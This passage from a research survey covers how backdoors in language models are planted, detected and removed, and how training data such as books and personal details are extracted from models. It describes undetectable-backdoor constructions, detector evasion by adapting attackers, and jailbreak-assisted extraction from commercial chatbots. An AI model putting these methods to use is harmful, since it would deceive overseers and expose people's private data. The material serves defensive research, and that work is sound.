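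| Unlearning another backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | Six models, 1 to 8 billion weights | Near 100% for the French switch in Llama 3.1 | From near zero to almost unchanged, depending on the pair | Mostly within a point of the control on three benchmarks |
| Planting and unlearning (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | Task success down about 4 percentage points with one form of unlearning |
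| BackFlush | Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 1.0% | Perplexity up from 5.7 to 6.4 |
| BackFlush | Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 0.8% | Perplexity up from 5.8 to 7.3 |
| BackFlush | Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.5% | 0.7% | Perplexity up from 5.5 to 6.1 |

Some of the effects on ability are misleading. Planting the backdoors had already damaged several of the models that Zeng and colleagues repaired. One scored 3.62 for helpfulness, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2, so part of its later gain was recovery. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the additional training itself reduced ability. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on a test of general knowledge when they planted the backdoors, and unlearning them did not restore the loss.

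### How would a defender know that removal had worked?

In all these experiments, the researchers used the real trigger to check whether the backdoor remained. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot do this. She can confirm that the model still works and that her own test backdoor is gone, but neither shows that the attacker's backdoor is gone. She also cannot use Bouger and colleagues' distance measure on the attacker's backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger.

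She could plant many kinds of test backdoor, keep some out of the unlearning, and see whether those disappear too. This would give her better evidence about similar backdoors, but the fixed sentences show how it could mislead her about a different kind.

In most of the tests, the attacker also did not prepare for removal. Zhan and colleagues prepared a backdoor to survive clean training, which raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-weight agent. Nobody has yet tried BEEAR, BackFlush or unlearning on that backdoor.

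Inspecting a model's internals may reveal traces of a backdoor that no longer show in its answers. Huang and colleagues examined one agent after removing its backdoor. It responded normally to the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked highly in its middle layers. The agent seemed to detect the trigger without acting on it. It is unknown whether a little further training could make the trigger cause a harmful action again.

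## Can a backdoor be found before it is triggered?

Cryptographers have proved that nobody could find certain backdoors in practice, even with full access to the weights. These proofs mostly concern attackers who design a network's weights. In experiments, however, researchers have found most of the ordinary backdoors they planted in language models. These experiments mostly concern backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data.

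### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program on past applications. But a dishonest firm could design the program so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, would get it approved. The firm could then sell these changes to applicants.

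The construction uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update comes from its real maker. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. She can use the secret key to sign any message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones.

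The firm treats each application as a message m, which contains the important details, and some unimportant digits z. It then adds a signature check to the honest classifier h:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing z with a signature of m. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature by chance, so every test the bank runs gives the answer the model would give without the backdoor. Guessing "florbix" would take months, but forging a signature of the usual strength would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

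Each signature is valid for only one message, so the trigger is different for every application. Even someone who has seen a hundred doctored applications cannot make a new one.

The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also applies only to an inspector who submits inputs and reads outputs. An inspector who could read the weights might recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise, but still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor. The researchers also proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

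### What the proofs cover when the weights are visible

For an inspector with full access to the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability only for two simple types of network. One of them computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer instead chooses a secret key k and draws gᵢ that look random but whose product with k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Because cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), adding k to an input reverses the sign of every term, which reverses the answer.

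The attacker can follow the customer's training procedure on the customer's data and cheat only in the choice of random numbers. No efficient program can tell these numbers from numbers chosen honestly unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. But the backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get k, the change itself.

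*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to any network whose developer obfuscates it before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how. For language models, the method also needs steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the kind of obfuscation they assume is still impractical.

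Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger kind of undetectability for a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Honest and backdoored training produce nearly the same distribution of weights, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, which is a more limited power than choosing a payload.

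### Why real backdoors may still be detectable

These theorems rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors people have planted in language models are hard to find. The 2022 proof for visible weights covers networks with one layer of random weights, whereas a large language model has dozens of trained layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls this gap substantial and tries to narrow it with backdoors for modern classifiers, but these backdoors are only conjectured to be undetectable.

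The attacker in these proofs also controls how the weights are made. Someone who poisons data can plant only what the model can learn from examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an argument by Kaneko that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. If this is right, an attacker could not use poisoned data to plant a rule as hard to learn as a signature check. The argument does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly.

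### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Two of the cryptographers behind the 2022 result later worked on a defence meant to remove backdoors without detecting them first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets 15% of its inputs wrong, scattered at random. Say that it keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and that a user who wants 37 + 25 fears that this sum is one of the bad ones. She picks a random number, such as 60, and asks three other questions:

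37 + 60 = 97

25 − 60 = −35, which becomes 65

97 + 65 = 162, which becomes 62

The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is about 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. She repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, which lets her correct the program without finding out which inputs were bad. With 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time.

This works because the answer to one addition can be worked out from the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct answers to requests for essays or computer programs, so the method doesn't yet apply to chat assistants.

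### Searching for the trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find backdoors. The organisers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 using Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference data. Each copy had a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The organisers poisoned 25% of the comparisons to make the backdoors strong.

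For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. Another model scored the answers, giving more harmful ones lower scores. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of just five tokens.

The two best of the 12 valid entries avoided most of this search by comparing the five models. All five were derived from the same model, and each one's trigger appeared unusually often in its training data. The contestants therefore expected the embeddings of the trigger's tokens to differ most between models. The winning team used this method to reduce the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four models and 480 for the fifth.

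| Strings added to the requests | Total score over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| The real triggers | −37.7 |

The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. But contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers gave hints about the triggers a month before the deadline. Rando and colleagues also point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different poison in each, as the contestants did.

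For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger. The string shared no tokens with that trigger, so it was in effect a jailbreak. Finding a string with harmful effects therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

Searches guided by gradients did much worse in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, where they recovered about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models. According to Khilar, the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

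### Searching for the payload

A tester can instead look for the backdoor's output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that recovers this output without knowing the trigger. When a model has learned to produce one fixed text, each word of that text strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. The tester therefore tries many possible opening words and checks whether the model continues any of them with unusual confidence.

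BAIT doesn't require access to the weights, so it partly answers the 2024 question of whether users of a commercial service could detect a backdoor. But it would probably find little in the German-switching model, because that model's payload is a different text each time.

### Getting a model to reveal its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use memorisation to find triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so a tester may be able to recover some of that text. The scanner works in three steps:

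1. Have the model generate text under many different settings, in the hope that it reproduces poisoned examples.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and measure how it affects the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Strings that disturb both in the way triggers do rank highest.

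The tester needs the model's weights but does not have to know the trigger or the payload. Ordinary malware scanners can catch malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, but they cannot find a learned backdoor, which contains no such code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the code varies from one answer to the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six such models.

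The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was a kind of content, an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that a model may not reproduce this kind of trigger often enough for anyone to notice. The full scanner might still find it, because the test used short texts and a single setting, while the full scanner tries hundreds of settings.

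Qin, Hua and colleagues also studied triggers that are situations rather than strings, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the defender already knew the payload and wanted to find out when it would appear. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train the suspect model to work out and state its own trigger.

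### Monitoring a model's internal activity

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested a simpler method on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They used linear probes, which measure how far a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a text) point in a chosen direction. To find a direction, a researcher can run the model on pairs of texts with opposite meanings, such as a question answered yes and the same question answered no, and subtract the average activations:

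v = mean(a for "yes") − mean(a for "no")

For a new input with activations a, the probe's score is the product v · a. A high score suggests that the model is about to produce its payload. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even with generic pairs that contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

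This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but a probe detects the backdoor only after the trigger has arrived, though still in time to block the answer. The operator must therefore run it on every request. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the probes also require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the same signal might be missing from another family of models or from a backdoor designed to evade probes.

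*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activations in more detail, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when triggered. Researchers at the French institute Inria used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. Disabling the most obvious feature may therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers already, so they were explaining a known backdoor rather than searching for an unknown one.

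### Examining the weights of an adapter

A site that hosts thousands of adapters may not be able to test each one on enough inputs to find a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to classify adapters without running them. The update BA in a LoRA adapter is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are called singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The researchers reasoned that a rule connecting one trigger to one response would concentrate the update in a few patterns.

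Two of their five statistics measure this concentration. With πⱼ as each singular value's share of the total, they are

E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ

H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ

For example, if an update has four singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, E is 0.80 and the entropy H is 0.71. If all four are 2.5, E is 0.25 and H is 1.39. The other three statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few of the update's numbers are extreme.

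The researchers calculated all five for four matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all the new adapters correctly.

The test was easier than a real search, because its adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector. Which statistics reveal a backdoor seems to depend on how the adapters were made. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the update alone perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' experiments, size was the least informative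 of the five statistics, with an AUROC of 57–61%.

Larger models may also be harder to inspect this way. Khilar cites a detector whose AUROC fell from 100% at 1.5 billion weights to 65% at 7 billion.

Tanveer built a scanner for whole models that combines weight statistics with a search for trigger tokens and an inspection of outputs. On 22 models used during its development, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label produced no false alarms, but the scanner never cleared a clean model, so users cannot rely on it to confirm that a download is safe.

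### Comparing a model with its parent

When the model it was fine-tuned from is public, an inspector can subtract that model's weights from the suspect model's and study only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar used this difference, ΔW, to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

A model that has learned to react to a certain word must have changed the matrices that process that word. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar took the numbers x(k) that represent it at a given layer of the parent model and measured the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's response:

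s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the layer's input matrices

Used directly, this score is almost worthless. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same parent:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

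Suppose that a common word scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score, z, is then 0.5. If the trigger "florbix" were a single token with a score of 2.0, a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z would be 6. Ranking by z would therefore put the trigger first, even though the common word has the higher raw score. In three cases where Khilar tested both versions, ranking by z revealed all three triggers and ranking by raw score revealed none.

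Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The payload was harmless. When the trigger was present, the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the procedure ranked highest, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the trigger. The procedure recovered none of the 16 triggers when Khilar played an attacker who knew how it worked.

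All of these models had fewer than 0.5 billion weights and had learned a single artificial task from data that was 12.5% poisoned. The method finds a trace of the trigger, which is not necessarily the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working.

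### Do these methods find the backdoor or just the fine-tuning?

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods of model diffing, which examines how a model differs from its parent. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers and a negative view of one person. They tested 12 settings in all, counting different training methods and disguised versions.

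Each method ends in a ranked list of words that should describe what fine-tuning changed. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method puts "whale" near the top. Some methods compare the two models' output probabilities or activations on ordinary text. The most successful one starts from ΔW and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output most. It then multiplies each direction v by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, and by the model's output matrix U, which turns the result into a score for every token:

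scores = U · norm(Jv)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before producing output. In 11 of the 12 settings, this method's ten highest-ranked words included one that named the backdoor's behaviour. Each type of method failed against some versions of the backdoors, and no single method withstood every evasion the researchers tried.

Petrowitsch and colleagues don't claim to have built a detector, because they scored each list by looking for a word they had chosen in advance. A real inspector would have to read the lists and judge whether anything in them was suspicious.

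They also trained a clean control for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One of their methods looks for the trigger rather than the behaviour, much as Khilar's does. It often ranked the real trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had found words the model had learned to recognise, whether or not they caused any harm.

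Khilar's experiments are less open to this objection, because the training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, and the method still ranked the trigger first. But decoys only test whether a method can pick out the trigger in a backdoored model. Testing for false alarms requires a clean model as a control. On six clean models that Khilar tested, an early version of a detector based on the same score raised two false alarms, and a corrected version raised none.

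| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | The weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter weights and 500 labelled adapters for each model | 150 of 150 adapters | 0 of 150 |
| Tanveer | The weights; the parent is optional | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 17, but all 17 "suspicious" |
| Khilar | The weights, the parent and several clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary triggers; 0 of 16 against an adapting attacker | 0 of 6 with the corrected detector |
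| Petrowitsch and colleagues, best method | The weights and the parent | Payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Not measured as a detector |

### Why most alarms can be false

In these experiments, a large share of the models had backdoors. Backdoored models are presumably much rarer on a public site, so an alarm there is more likely to be false.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or 8.3%, would have a backdoor.

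In general, if a share p of models have a backdoor, the detector catches a share c of them, and its false alarm rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

The table keeps c at 90% and f at 1%, and changes only how common backdoors are.

| Backdoored models | Real alarms per 100,000 models | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
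| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The same detector could therefore be very useful to an investigator who has reason to suspect a model, but a nuisance to a site that scans every upload.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would require getting no false alarms on about 3,300 clean models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports no false alarms on 13 models, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%.

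False alarms matter less if they are easy to check. A detector that gives only a score leaves the site with 1,089 suspicious models and no obvious next step. If it also identifies a likely trigger, someone can add that trigger to a few hundred ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This test would expose the false alarms that Petrowitsch and colleagues found with their controls, where the model had learned to recognise certain words but behaved normally when they appeared.

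## What can be recovered of the data a model was trained on?

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* works because models reproduce some of the poisoned text in their training data. They also reproduce ordinary text, including people's contact details and, in a few cases, nearly whole books. Most training text cannot be recovered this way, and how much can be recovered varies greatly by text and model.

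### Why models memorise

Training lowers a model's loss by raising the probability it gives to each token of the training text. For most text, general patterns such as grammar and common facts are enough. But no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number. If a model considers every digit equally likely, its loss on a ten-digit number is

−ln(0.1¹⁰) ≈ 23

The model can bring its training loss on the number close to zero only by storing the number. Each additional copy in the training data pushes the weights further in the same direction.

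*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training data when the model was larger, when the text was repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. All three relationships were log-linear. For example, each doubling of the number of copies added about the same amount of memorised text.

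A longer prompt makes a model more likely to output a continuation it has stored, but doesn't change what is stored. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried prompts of 25 to 800 tokens on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Longer prompts revealed more of several books, but the gains levelled off and some passages never appeared.

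Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, estimated that training text memorised word for word took up about 10% of the capacity of GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion weights.

### With and without the original text

Someone who already has a document can give a model the beginning and see whether it produces the rest. Nasr and colleagues call text that passes this test "discoverably" memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual version, which prompts the model with 50 tokens and checks the next 50.

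Text is "extractably" memorised if an outsider, who doesn't have its beginning to use as a prompt, can find another prompt that makes the model produce it. In 2021, Carlini and others extracted about 600 passages from the early model GPT-2 by prompting it with scraps of web text and looking up its answers on Google. These passages made up only about 0.00001% of its training data, whereas tests that prompted models with the true beginnings of training texts suggested that many had memorised around 1% of their data.

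Nasr and colleagues showed that most of this gap arose because the answers were hard to check. They prompted open models with random five-token pieces of Wikipedia and automatically searched the models' training data for every output passage of 50 tokens or more. One billion tokens of output per model contained between several hundred thousand and several million different 50-token sequences from the training data.

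They also compared the two definitions on GPT-Neo, using a sample with an unusually large amount of memorised text. The outsider's method recovered a little over a third of the passages that the model could complete from their true beginnings. It also found 618 passages that the method using true beginnings had missed.

### Extraction as a probability

Chat assistants usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorised passage once and something else the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured the probability of the whole passage z after a given prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

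p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_T)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and should appear about once in 200 tries. One passage from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 35% in a Llama model, so three tries would usually be enough. With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate p(z) without sampling.

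A good model can sometimes guess a short continuation, so the probability shows memorisation only if it is too high to be explained by guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from newer articles. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. But the newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

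A passage can also be memorised and still be practically impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The least likely memorised passages in the books they tested would take longer than the age of the universe to extract by random sampling at a thousand tries per second, although a systematic search can find some unlikely passages much faster.

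### What ChatGPT had stored

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. They used an unusual kind of prompt that made it stop behaving like an assistant and produce text resembling web pages. ChatGPT had appeared to have memorised almost nothing when they tested it with their random prompts. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, a lower rate than for any other model they tested. They told OpenAI about the problem 90 days before publishing.

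The researchers also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 long passages they had already extracted from it. ChatGPT correctly produced the next 50 tokens only 3.5% of the time, while a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation did so 75% of the time. The text was therefore still in the weights, but post-training had made the chat model unlikely to produce it. An ordinary privacy test of the chat model would have missed nearly all of this text.

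Since OpenAI had not published how it trained the two models, other differences between them might explain part of the gap. Meta released the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 both before and after post-training, which allowed a cleaner comparison. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the pretrained version reproduced a lot of text from books and the assistant version very little. After they fine-tuned the assistant on novels by Haruki Murakami, it again reproduced most of the memorised text from other authors' books.

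### Books in open-weight models

Researchers often study memorisation with books because they can compare the output with a known original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They started a new prompt every ten characters through each book, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50.

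The table shows how much of a book lay in passages that a model would produce with at least the given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* book | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
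| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but an average would hide how much memorisation differed between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3.

These percentages come from testing passages separately, each with the true text as its prompt. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also showed that Llama 3.1 70B could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its first few words. As a check, they ran their passage test on four books published after the model's training and found no memorised text except copyright notices and popular quotations.

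### Books in commercial models

Commercial services give users less control over a model, and their developers add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these services in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked for the text that followed. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

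| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects where it stopped rather than how much it had memorised. Starting from other chapters revealed more memorised text.

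*Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results don't show how much text can be recovered from current ones.

### The disputed figure of 85–90%

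Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of 81 other books. They collected 100 answers to each summary and counted a word of the book as recovered if any answer contained it in a run of at least five matching words.

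*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this measure is invalid. Cooper also worked on the two studies of books described above, which used stricter measures. He points out that researchers normally require a match of about 37 words, because a capable model can easily produce five matching words by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the book's wording, which a model could reassemble without having memorised anything. Liu and colleagues did not run the obvious check of repeating the procedure on books published after the models were trained.

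Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they trained on Murakami and tested on books by other authors, they recovered an average of 48.5% of each book, but 76.6% of the recovered text came from runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the recovered text, or roughly 2.7% of the average book. They compared the results with unrelated books to estimate chance matches, but this would not show how much a book's own summary had helped.

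Still, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and matches that long are hard to explain away. So fine-tuning can make a model reproduce a large part of some books, but the headline figure greatly overstates what the experiment showed for most books.

### Personal data is a different problem

The percentages for books are a poor guide to the risk to a particular person. The web contains many copies and quotations of popular books, but a person's phone number may appear on only one or two pages, so a model is less likely to memorise it. Copyright disputes often depend on how much of a work a model can reproduce, whereas a person can be harmed if it reproduces a single line about them.

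Length is also a poor test for memorised personal data. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so it falls below the usual threshold. But the chance of guessing a random ten-digit number in one try is one in ten billion, so a correct number next to the right name is good evidence of memorisation.

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and checked these against a large collection of web text. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details rather than invented ones.

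These outputs came from prompts designed to extract training data, so the rate does not apply to ordinary conversations. The details were also already on the public web. Fine-tuning a model on a company's private records could expose information that is not available there. An attacker who can plant a backdoor may be able to increase such leaks.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. This reveals less than extraction, but it can still expose sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of cancer patients, showing that someone's record was in the data would reveal the diagnosis.

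The basic test relies on a model's loss usually being lower on text from its training data. But the loss is also low on any easily predicted text, so the tester compares it with the loss of a reference model that did not train on the text:

score(x) = L_reference(x) − L_model(x)

Suppose a private letter has an average loss of 2.1 under the suspect model and 2.9 under the reference model. Its score is the difference, 0.8, which suggests that the suspect model trained on it. A form letter with a loss of 0.4 under both models scores zero, even though its loss is much lower.

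Early tests of this kind seemed to work on large language models, but researchers later doubted them, as the title of *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests. One problem was the choice of texts. If all the training texts date from before 2023 and all the others are newer, a test can score well just by distinguishing old topics from new ones. The Wikipedia comparison by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could have a milder form of this problem, because the articles outside the training data were all newer, but differences in topic are unlikely to explain exact matches of 50 tokens.

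A stronger test, called LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. It then compares how likely the suspect model's loss would be in each group:

Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that x was in the training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) ran this test on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The test's AUROC was above the 50% expected from guessing but below 70% in practical settings. This is weak evidence about any single document, and running the test on a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive because it requires training many copies of the model.

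Extracting a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence that the text was in the training data. But failing to extract a text does not show that it was absent, since models do not memorise most of what they train on.

### Removing, blocking and unlearning

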